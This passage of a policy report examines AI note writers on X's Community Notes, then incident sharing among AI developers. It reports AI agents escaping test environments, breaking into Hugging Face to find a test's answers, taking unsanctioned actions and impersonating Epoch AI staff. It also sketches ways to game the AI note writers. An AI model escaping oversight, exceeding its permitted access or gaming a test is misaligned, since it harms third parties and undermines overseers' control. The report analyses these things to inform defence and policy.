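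| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Human writers would do badly under this rule. Raters find 10.4 percent of their notes helpful and 9.0 percent unhelpful, counting only notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings. The difference is a hit rate of 1.4 percent, which would limit a program to the minimum of five notes a day. But a program can submit only two a day if eight of its last ten notes with a verdict were unhelpful.

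X also chooses which posts the programs see. It sorts posts into four feeds according to how strongly users have signaled that something is wrong, either by requesting a note or by asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether the post is true. In June 2026 the smallest feed averaged 428 posts a day and the largest 24,389. Programs with good records can use the larger feeds, where posts arrive sooner. The median post was about three hours old when it reached the largest feed and ten hours old when it reached the smallest.

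After a program submits a note, people rate it the same way they rate human-written notes, and the same bridging algorithm scores it. The rating form labels it as AI-written in purple text.

### X's own writer

The main user of this interface is the Community Writer, an open-source program that X runs. It first predicts which posts are likely to end up with a published note and drops most of the others. Two versions of Grok, one with extra training on what raters found helpful in the past, then research each remaining post and draft notes. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed, repeat recent mistakes, or cite sources that don't match the post's images. After submitting a note, the program checks its ratings every minute and can delete it after as few as three ratings if it looks likely to fail.

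Between June 2 and June 29, 2026, the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts. It submitted about 40,000 of them, and X published about 3,600.

### Why ratings are scarcer than notes

A note generally needs at least ten ratings from volunteers before X will publish it. In June, 54 percent of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer than ten. Drafting another note takes very little effort, so the Community Writer's filters mostly exist to avoid wasting raters' time. Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer wrote 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of published ones while using only 22 percent of all ratings.

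In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the US think tank R Street Institute, Purnell (2026) found a similar advantage in X's public data from September 2025 to March 2026. Raters supplied 304 ratings for each AI note that X published and 908 for each human one.

Purnell's data contain about 33.6 million ratings of 424,000 notes, an average of about 79 each, but some notes get many ratings while others get almost none. Purnell suggests sending raters first to notes by writers with good records, and estimates that full ratings for 7,040 neglected AI notes would have led X to publish 6,193 more. That estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the neglected notes are as good as the ones many people rated.

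More attention also wouldn't help every note. The 7,040 were only about a third of the AI notes awaiting a verdict. According to Purnell, the rest are waiting because a filter holds back notes supported mainly by one political side.

### How AI notes compare with human ones

AI notes did better than human ones on most of Purnell's measures.

| | AI writers | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
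| Published | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rejected | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Published, among notes that got a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Median time from writing to verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Published, notes on politics | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| Published, notes on war and conflict | 13.2% | 7.1% |
| Published, notes on celebrities and entertainment | 22.2% | 11.2% |

Part of the gap could come from the kinds of notes people write. About 18 percent of human notes argue that a post is not misleading, which AI writers can't do. But even if X had published none of those, the publication rate for the remaining human notes would be only about 10.8 percent. All of the AI notes cited a link, compared with 88 percent of human notes, and raters called the AI notes biased or speculative less often.

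AI writers' main weakness is judging when a post needs a correction. In about one in six ratings of their notes, the rater said the note wasn't needed. Purnell gives the example of an AI writer that correctly identified the origin of a meme character but didn't recognize that the post was a joke. The operator of the first AI writer to get a note published found the same problem and added a stronger filter for satire and rhetorical questions.

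The average also includes some very good human writers. In November 2025, Indicator reported that an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle had more published notes than anyone else, 174 out of 1,143, or about 15%. The leading human had 105 out of 443, or about 24%.

The AI advantage seems to have narrowed as volume grew. In June 2026 X published about 9 percent of the Community Writer's submissions, half the rate Purnell found earlier for AI writers, although deleted notes may be counted differently in the two figures.

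A published note can also be wrong. According to Columbia Journalism Review, a bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle wrote a mistaken note about a video of a "No Kings" protest and later corrected it.

### Six accounts with one owner

AI writers' share of published notes rose quickly. Indicator found that eight AI writers wrote half of all published notes in early May 2026, and its *AI Community Notes tracker* now follows the share over time.

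| Period | Writers counted | Share of published notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Eight AI accounts | 5–10% a day | Columbia Journalism Review |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | 13.9% | Purnell |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% | Indicator |
| June 2026 | Community Writer | 52% | Miller and colleagues |
| September 2026 | Six Community Writer accounts | 55% | DiResta |

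Human writing was concentrated too, but much less so. Indicator found that half of all notes published in 2024 came from the top 7.5 percent of authors. With 30,000 to 40,000 people writing notes each month, that group would include at least a couple of thousand.

Until autumn 2026, outsiders didn't know who ran the leading AI accounts. In May, Indicator described the people behind them as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. In June, Purnell wrote that small operators, often individuals, ran the most productive ones, and used this to argue against state AI laws that such operators would struggle to follow. Then X's engineers published their paper and code, and DiResta's *Briefing* (2026), in an item written with Indicator's staff, reported that X ran the accounts behind most published notes. In September, X's six accounts wrote more than 90 percent of all AI notes.

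X's accounts follow the same admission rules and quotas as everyone else's, and Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer uses only the public interface. But X doesn't have to pay outside prices for Grok or for searching X posts, which are among the most common sources in notes. An unpaid outsider could hardly afford to draft 240,000 notes a month.

### Building a note writer for the midterms

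Renée DiResta, a researcher who has studied election rumors for years, built an AI note writer for the 2026 midterms and describes the experience in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). The note writer monitors requests for notes about US elections, looks for evidence, and has several models draft notes and check one another's work. DiResta approves each note before submitting it.

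The first difficulty was finding evidence. Every note needs a source, but many state and local government websites block automated visitors. An election official may explain an incident in a Facebook post that people can read but the bot can't. The bot then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information. Other rumors concern events that nobody has explained yet, and some of these rumors turn out to be true. Someone with local knowledge has to investigate them, which a model generally can't do.

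Getting raters to agree was even harder, as the unpublished notes on the Spencer Pratt rumor, some of them written by AI, had already shown. DiResta's bot later wrote a note about a viral false claim that the candidate James Talarico was in a mental institution, which was much like the invented story of the hospitalized mayor.

### Do AI writers make lying more expensive?

AI-written notes could make manipulation harder, because a manipulator gains less from a false post if a correction appears sooner, and has to post more if corrections appear on more posts.

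AI writers have made proposing notes faster. When the Community Writer and somebody else both wrote a note on the same post, the Community Writer's came first 60 percent of the time. But the wait for ratings hasn't shortened to match, and AI notes were slightly less likely than human ones to reach a verdict within two hours (12.7 percent compared with 16.3 percent). If the median post enters the largest feed after three hours, and a note then waits six hours for a verdict, the correction appears roughly nine hours after the post, though medians don't strictly add up. That would be half the 18-hour delay that Chuai and colleagues measured, but still too late for most of a false post's early reposts and for the people who had traded on it.

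Corrections have also become more common. X published 86 percent more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. Of the posts with a published note in June, 42 percent had no human-written note, published or unpublished. People might have written some of those notes if a program hadn't done so first, but the program doesn't seem to have driven them away. The Community Writer submitted 40,000 notes, 41 percent of the total. Everyone else, mostly people, submitted nearly 60,000, about as many as people wrote each month before the Community Writer dominated.

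Yet the posts that matter most to a political manipulator remain largely uncorrected. The NewsGuard study, released in October 2026 when AI accounts were already writing most of the notes published on X, found no note on 93.1 percent of sampled posts with false midterm claims.

X's rules may help explain this. A program's quota depends on how often raters agree with its notes, and the Community Writer's filters predict that agreement. A true correction that one party's supporters reject counts the same as a pointless one. If a writer took on more election rumors and its hit rate fell from 10 to 5 percent, its daily limit would fall from 50 notes to 15. The Community Writer also drops posts that few people have seen, so a manipulator could avoid both the AI writer and the raters by spreading one lie across many small posts, though that takes more accounts.

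### Do they make it cheaper?

AI programs have not flooded the raters with notes so far, though that remains a worry. According to DiResta's *Briefing*, 88 percent of all notes are stuck without a verdict, a share that has barely changed in three years. The quotas seem to be restraining operators who want to keep their access.

The published rules would do less against a manipulator who didn't care about keeping access. If one registered 100 programs, using phone plans that Selvam and colleagues estimated at $3 a month each, and all of them passed the automatic checks, the programs could submit 1,000 notes a day for two days, until each had written 20, and then at most about 500 a day. In June, people and programs together proposed roughly 3,500 a day. About $300 and some computing could raise the daily number of new notes awaiting ratings by more than a quarter just before an election. X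 could presumably spot and suspend so many new accounts, but raters might already have spent time on their notes.

Shared errors are a second worry, as they were with the trading agents that were copies of one model. The Community Writer's two drafting models and the model that predicts whether a draft will succeed are all versions of Grok, so they may well miss the same mistakes. Researchers have not measured how often AI note writers make the same mistakes. Other operators use different models and methods. Mahadevan, in *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, describes a bot built on Anthropic's Claude that is allowed to cite only links from real search results, because an earlier version made some up. But other operators' bots now write few of the AI notes.

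A manipulator could exploit this similarity. X has published the Community Writer's code and the prompts for both drafting models. The manipulator could use them with Grok to test dozens of versions of a false story in private, then post one that the program does not correct. Human writers might still catch it. They remain important, since 30 percent of posts with a published note in June had no AI note.

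The owner's control is harder to assess. Social Media Today reported that Elon Musk has called Grok's sourcing "terrible" and promised to overhaul it. Some of his own false election claims went without notes. A change to Grok could affect over half of published notes, both in which posts they address and which sources they cite. Raters could reject slanted notes, but they can only approve notes that have been written.

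The data show no sign of such a slant so far. The news sites that AI notes cited most in Purnell's data included Reuters, the BBC, *The New York Times* and Fox News, though those notes date from before X's accounts became dominant. Published prompts would reveal a crude instruction to spare certain people, but not a preference the model picked up in training. For now the clearer risk is dependence on X's six accounts. If X switched them off, more than half of published notes could disappear until other writers filled the gap.

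### Who should do the rating?

X has kept to Li and colleagues' principle that people decide which notes appear. Since February 2026, people have also helped revise notes before that decision. In Collaborative Notes, Grok drafts a note and contributors improve it through ratings and written suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

The shortage of ratings creates pressure to abandon the principle. Purnell proposes using several AI models as raters, trained to represent different political perspectives. Their ratings would be clearly labeled, count for less than human ratings, and mainly help bring good notes to people's attention. This could shorten the six-hour wait, which is now probably the largest part of the delay.

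Using AI raters would also weaken the main protection against manipulation, which is that the raters who agree are separate people. One operator would control the models trained to rate from both sides, much like the simulated accounts that Selvam and colleagues spread across the viewpoint line. If the same company also ran the AI writers, it could produce both a note and the agreement needed to publish it. The risk would be lower if AI raters only chose which notes people see first, since every published note would still need support from people on both sides.

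## Does sharing incidents between AI developers make attacks costlier?

If X suspends a manipulator's accounts, the manipulator can take the same script, and perhaps the same phone numbers, to another platform that has no record of them. Companies can make this harder by warning one another through an incident channel, which organizations use to report attacks and failures to one another, the public or an authority. AI developers have a particular reason to set one up, because a trick that gets around one model's safeguards often works on others.

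### What a warning is worth

A warning from one developer to others can make an attack unprofitable. Suppose someone spends $30,000 developing a way around AI models' safeguards. It would work once against each of five developers, earning $20,000 each time. If the victims say nothing, the attacker earns $100,000, a profit of $70,000. If the first victim warns the other four and they all block the attack, the attacker earns only $20,000, a loss of $10,000.

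Warnings rarely work perfectly. If each of the other four developers blocks the attack with probability s, the attacker's average profit is:

$20,000 × [1 + 4 × (1 − s)] − $30,000

| Later attempts that warnings stop | Average number of successes | Cost per success | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $6,000 | $70,000 |
| Half | 3 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Seven in eight | 1.5 | $20,000 | $0 |
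| All | 1 | $30,000 | −$10,000 |

Warnings that stop half of the later attempts cost the attacker $40,000 but still leave the attack profitable. If each success were worth only $10,000, stopping half would eliminate the profit.

Developers' speed in sharing incidents matters because an attacker can try to finish before the warning arrives. If someone attacks all five developers within the same hour, a warning that arrives that evening is too late to hinder them. But the attacker has to prepare everything in advance and can't learn from the first attempt.

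The warning also has to describe something others can recognize, which security staff call a signature. If it contains only the exact text of the attack, the attacker can reword the attack. If a language model produces each new version for $2,000, four new versions cost $8,000, so the warning lowers the attacker's profit only from $70,000 to $62,000. But if the warning explains the underlying weakness and the other developers fix it, the attacker has to spend another $30,000 on a new method to earn $20,000.

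Finally, the companies that receive the warning have to act on it, which takes staff time and may mean blocking some honest users. The companies also have to trust the sender, because a manipulator who could post in the channel might report honest accounts as fake. Most such channels therefore restrict who can join.

The same reasoning applies to fake accounts. At the price Selvam and colleagues used, ten phone plans cost $30 a month. A manipulator who uses the ten numbers on five platforms pays $6 per platform. If the first platform to catch the accounts shares the numbers with the others, the manipulator needs ten new numbers for each one, at $30 per platform. But sharing customers' phone numbers raises privacy problems, and a mistake would shut an innocent person out of all five platforms.

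### Phishing sites that stayed up

The best measurements of what happens when companies don't warn one another come from phishing, in which criminals copy banks' websites to collect customers' passwords. Banks hire "takedown" companies to get these sites removed. In *The consequence of non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2008) analyzed six months of lists of phishing sites from several sources, including two takedown companies that gave their lists to the researchers but not to each other.

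Each company often didn't know about phishing sites that the other had already found, even when it had a contract to protect the bank being impersonated. Moore told Harvard Magazine that this was true of more than a third of the pages impersonating banks. According to Clayton's Light Blue Touchpaper post, *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, sites stayed up about five days longer when the company under contract never learned of them, and about two days longer when it learned late. Moore and Clayton estimated that the delays put an extra $326 million a year at risk, using what Clayton called a "rough and ready" model.

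These figures come from comparing sites, not from an experiment. Sites that a company missed may have been better hidden, and might have lasted longer even with a shared list. But the $326 million covers gaps between only two companies' lists, and other companies were in the same business.

The researchers measured how long phishing sites lasted, not what criminals spent, but the two are related. Suppose a site catches victims at a steady rate, and a company that knows about it can have it removed in a day, which Moore says is typical. A site that lasts five days longer then catches six times as many victims, so with shared lists the criminal would need six sites to steal as much. The real multiple is probably smaller, since a phishing email presumably gets most of its clicks soon after it arrives.

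Antivirus companies have shared samples of suspicious code since the early 1990s. Moore tried to persuade the takedown companies to share their lists in the same way, but they refused.

### Why companies hold back

Eric Olson, a vice president at the takedown company Cyveillance, explained the refusal in a comment under Clayton's post. He said that finding phishing sites takes expensive technology and staff. If the best companies had to give away what they found, he argued, they would put their money into other products, and banks would be left with the worst companies.

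Developers who share incident findings face a version of the free-rider problem. Suppose that investigating an incident properly costs a company $100,000, and that the findings are worth $60,000 to each of five companies. Together they would gain $300,000, but no company would pay $100,000 for its own $60,000 share, so each would prefer that another company investigate.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modeled how companies share security information in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. Companies that share can reach the same level of security for less money, so each spends less. Sharing can leave everyone safer and richer, but each company does even better if it uses what the others share and shares nothing itself. Without a reward or penalty to prevent this, the agreement breaks down and companies spend too little on security.

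Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by adding competition for customers. In their model, sharing information and spending on security each give a company reason to do more of the other. The gains are larger when companies sell similar products, which suggests that rivals may gain the most from cooperating.

AI developers sell similar products, and unlike takedown companies they don't sell their lists of attacks, so Olson's objection applies to them less. Another commenter on Clayton's post suggested that the takedown companies were playing an "assurance game", in which each would gladly share if it were confident that the others would too. AI developers mainly need a trustworthy way to begin if they are in the same position, but they need lasting incentives if Gordon and colleagues' model describes them better.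 *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes one such incentive, a deposit that each developer would pay before joining a reporting scheme and get back in installments as long as it took part in good faith.

Legal and reputational risks probably deter AI developers from sharing incidents more than free riding does. A developer that reports an attack may be admitting that its safeguards failed, and a lawyer or a competitor could use the report against it. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the largest developers set up, warns that sharing quickly loses its value if members fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends legal "safe harbors", rules that protect companies from liability arising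 from what they report.

A company that publishes its safety test results can look less safe than one that runs the same tests and publishes nothing. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures showing that its Claude Opus 5.5 model tried to leave its secure testing environment in 1.5 percent of certain test runs. The model could not complete those tests without leaving, so the figure doesn't describe its ordinary behavior.

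### Who learns, and how fast

A company that discovers an attack can tell other companies, the public or a government. The choice affects how soon others are warned and how much attackers can learn from the warning.

| | Other developers | The public | Authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns | Members of a closed group | Everyone, including small platforms | One government office, at first |
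| How fast | Possibly within hours, but nobody publishes the times | Days to months | Deadlines from two to fifteen days |
| What attackers learn | Little, unless a member leaks it | Whatever the report contains | Little, unless the office publishes it |

The main channel among developers is an agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. Six companies took part in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share three kinds of information:

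- weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards;
- threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models;
- "capabilities of concern", such as helping to make weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

Members may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to improve their defenses or tests. This limit partly addresses the worry about competitors, and the Forum designed the arrangement to comply with antitrust law.

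It is hard to tell how much the agreement has achieved. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, said the details of how it was implemented and used were unclear. The Forum's later brief calls the first year's results "promising" and reports "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. The brief gives no examples and leaves out how many warnings were shared and how long they took to arrive. Moore and Clayton could measure the harm from not sharing only because two companies gave them their lists, and no outsider has had comparable access here.

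Public reports reach far more people, but they can be slow. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models, including for the influence campaigns described earlier. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that was using its Claude model. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts, informed the affected organizations and contacted the authorities. It published its report on November 13, about two months after the discovery. That was too late to stop the campaign, but other companies could learn from the report what to look for.

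Laws requiring developers to report incidents to authorities are only now taking effect. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice under the act sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

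A report to an authority protects other companies only if the authority passes it on. California keeps individual reports out of its public records and will publish anonymized summaries once a year, starting in 2027. This keeps the details from attackers, but an annual summary is far too slow to serve as a warning.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Some of the AI agents in the test escaped the testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. The public learned about this in stages.

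| Date in 2026 | Who reported | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An unidentified AI agent had broken into part of its systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI | The agents were running on OpenAI's own models |
| July 27 | Hugging Face | A detailed timeline, which the company later corrected |
| August 26 | METR and Redwood Research | Outside researchers' account of how the agents behaved |

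Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had informed law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. It did not know whose model was responsible, and it treated the breach as a possible crime by an unknown attacker until OpenAI came forward five days later.

It isn't clear when OpenAI connected its agent to the intrusion. Smith, in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*, relays a Reuters report that the intrusion lasted from July 11 to 13 and that OpenAI made the connection only several days later. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained "several inaccuracies" without saying what they were. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but gave no date.

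By July 28, OpenAI had also told a software company about flaws that its models had found, and was contacting the owners of other online services where the agents had used somebody's account. It notified the EU authorities as well. Hugging Face is not one of the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, so it would not have received a warning directly through that channel.

The most notable response came from a competitor, Anthropic, which announced in late July that its own models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during security tests. Wright (2026) suggests in *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* that nobody might have noticed these incidents without OpenAI's disclosure less than two weeks earlier. Anthropic then paused outside security tests of its unreleased models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI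 in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that by early September Anthropic had also paused some of its training, as OpenAI had done.

One developer's warning could help others partly because developers rely on the same contractors. The legal-technology group EDRM (2026) points out that one security company, Irregular, ran the testing environments involved in Anthropic's incidents, in one that Meta disclosed, and in a separate one involving OpenAI's models. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular described reviewing its own environments after the disclosures. A mistake at a shared contractor can affect several developers, so correcting it can protect all of them.

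OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes a plan to centralize and strengthen its own incident response. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the company will also restrict internet access during tests, isolate its testing environments further and monitor models' reasoning more closely.

Even a prominent warning didn't prevent a similar incident. Between July 25 and 28, a few days after OpenAI's statement, agents that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing targeted real people and organizations online. The institute found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test in 10 of its 122 test runs. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran. OpenAI's agents had escaped from an environment without open internet access, so the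 institute may not have thought its own test carried the same risk. This is another example of the signature problem, since a warning about escaping agents may not help testers who give their agents internet access.

The institute informed GitHub and the affected users before publishing its findings in early August, about a week after it noticed the problem. It advised other evaluators to give agents internet access only where a test needs it, monitor tests in real time, and design them assuming that a capable model may exceed its instructions.

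These agents were pursuing a test's goal, not working for someone who had weighed the expected profit. The case therefore shows how quickly a warning can spread and who acts on it, but not whether a warning would make a paying attacker give up.

### Agents posing as Epoch AI's staff

A smaller incident followed in October 2026. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which AI agents probed the research group's website and impersonated its staff. The events happened during an outside evaluation of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as people intend) and involved the company Trajectory Labs. The agents did not access any private data.

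Epoch AI published a report on its site that named Trajectory Labs and described what the agents had attempted. It isn't clear what other evaluators have changed in response. The events came about two months after the British institute published its advice, which suggests that either the advice had not reached every evaluator or following it was not enough.

Impersonating Epoch AI's staff could also mislead people who trade prediction market contracts on AI progress, because the group publishes widely used measurements of it. Epoch AI's public report gave traders and journalists a reason to check such messages with the group directly, which a private warning among the six largest AI developers would not have done.

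### What the laws miss

Neither case became public because of a reporting law. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, describes the same problem with recent incidents in general. The public learned of them from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that the agents had attacked.

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. The state's definition of a critical safety incident focuses on severe outcomes, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The EU received a notification, but its rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to share lessons with one another.

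GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but didn't) and what models do during training, testing and internal use. Both 2026 cases happened during tests, and the Epoch AI incident looks like a near miss. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of the most serious incidents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did investigate the Hugging Face breach, but its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the work of three people who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR had made clear it would answer a specific set of questions and not look for every root cause.

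Other recommendations would require developers to preserve certain records and would make it easier to trace an agent to its operator. This could have helped Hugging Face during the five days when it didn't know who had attacked it. It could also help Transluce, a nonprofit that publishes reports of unusual activity by AI agents in a public feed called *Incident Investigations*. One October post describes agents searching historical newspapers through an unexpected route, with both the model and the operator unknown. Another covers attempts to get around website restrictions by models including Grok 4.5 and MiniMax M3, whose developers were not part of the Frontier Model Forum's pilot.

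GovAI also proposes testing safe harbors for companies that report early and honestly, and requiring developers to plan fixes, show that they have made them and share what they learned. Of these steps, sharing the lessons would matter most to the next target, since a report that only a regulator sees doesn't make the same attack harder elsewhere.

The Frontier Model Forum disagrees about near misses, arguing that they are usually better shared voluntarily. It says broad legal requirements could produce so many reports that important ones get missed, and could make companies reluctant to talk to one another. The Forum's members have an interest in keeping those requirements narrow because they would be subject to them, but its concern about too many reports is reasonable.

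In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider a problem. Many of the cases were not public. Some came from tests that deliberately encouraged models to misbehave, some were failed attempts, and investigators knew of no real-world harm from most of them. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 148 additions to the public AI Incident Database between May and July. The two numbers measure different things, since the database mostly collects publicly reported harms, but they show that companies know about many incidents that outsiders don't.

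If a developer received 20,000 raw reports from its peers, reviewing them at ten minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours. AI models could do much of the sorting. Under a sensible rule, developers would still report patterns, such as a new way of escaping a test, instead of every occurrence.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts events that could have caused harm as incidents and draws on nine examples from other industries. Aviation offers a possible compromise between the positions of GovAI and the Forum. US airlines must report accidents to the government, while pilots can voluntarily report near misses to a separate system run by NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. A similar system for AI could collect near misses without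 making every report a legal risk.

### The case for secrecy

Publishing too much too early can help attackers. For example, X's open code could help someone predict which ratings a note needs. In the invented example, the original attacker spent $30,000 developing a method, an expense an imitator can avoid if a report describes the method in full. Suppose four of the five developers fix the weakness immediately and the last takes a month. An imitator who spends $2,000 adapting the published method can make $20,000 from the slow developer. If the warning had been private, that developer would have been exposed only to the original attacker.

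Early reports can also be wrong. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* traces how Hugging Face revised its account as it learned more. On July 30 the company clarified that the breach did not involve the team behind the security test OpenAI had used. Until then, readers could have wrongly blamed that team. The Forum argues that very short deadlines produce unreliable reports, because companies have to explain an incident before they understand it.

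But secrecy also protects companies from embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason a company has for it. OpenAI wrote on July 28 that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach. In September, outside researchers identified attacks that OpenAI had not disclosed, on targets including Australian government websites and the University of New Mexico (Nolan, 2026, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*). Their report suggested that some of OpenAI's agents might still have been active in recent weeks. These attacks may have been less severe than the Hugging Face breach, so OpenAI's statement may have been accurate, but the organizations its agents had probed still needed to know about them.

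A company can warn those able to fix the weakness, wait for the fix, and then publish enough for others to recognize a similar attack. OpenAI did roughly this with the software company, and the British institute did so with GitHub. The wait should depend on the slowest organization that needs to make a change, but it needs a limit, or one slow company could keep everyone else uninformed.

Publication matters more for smaller organizations. A prediction-market platform, a local news site or a forum operator isn't a member of the Frontier Model Forum and doesn't receive reports sent to California or Brussels. If a group of AI agents has been posing as journalists on one platform, a public report may be the only warning the next target gets.
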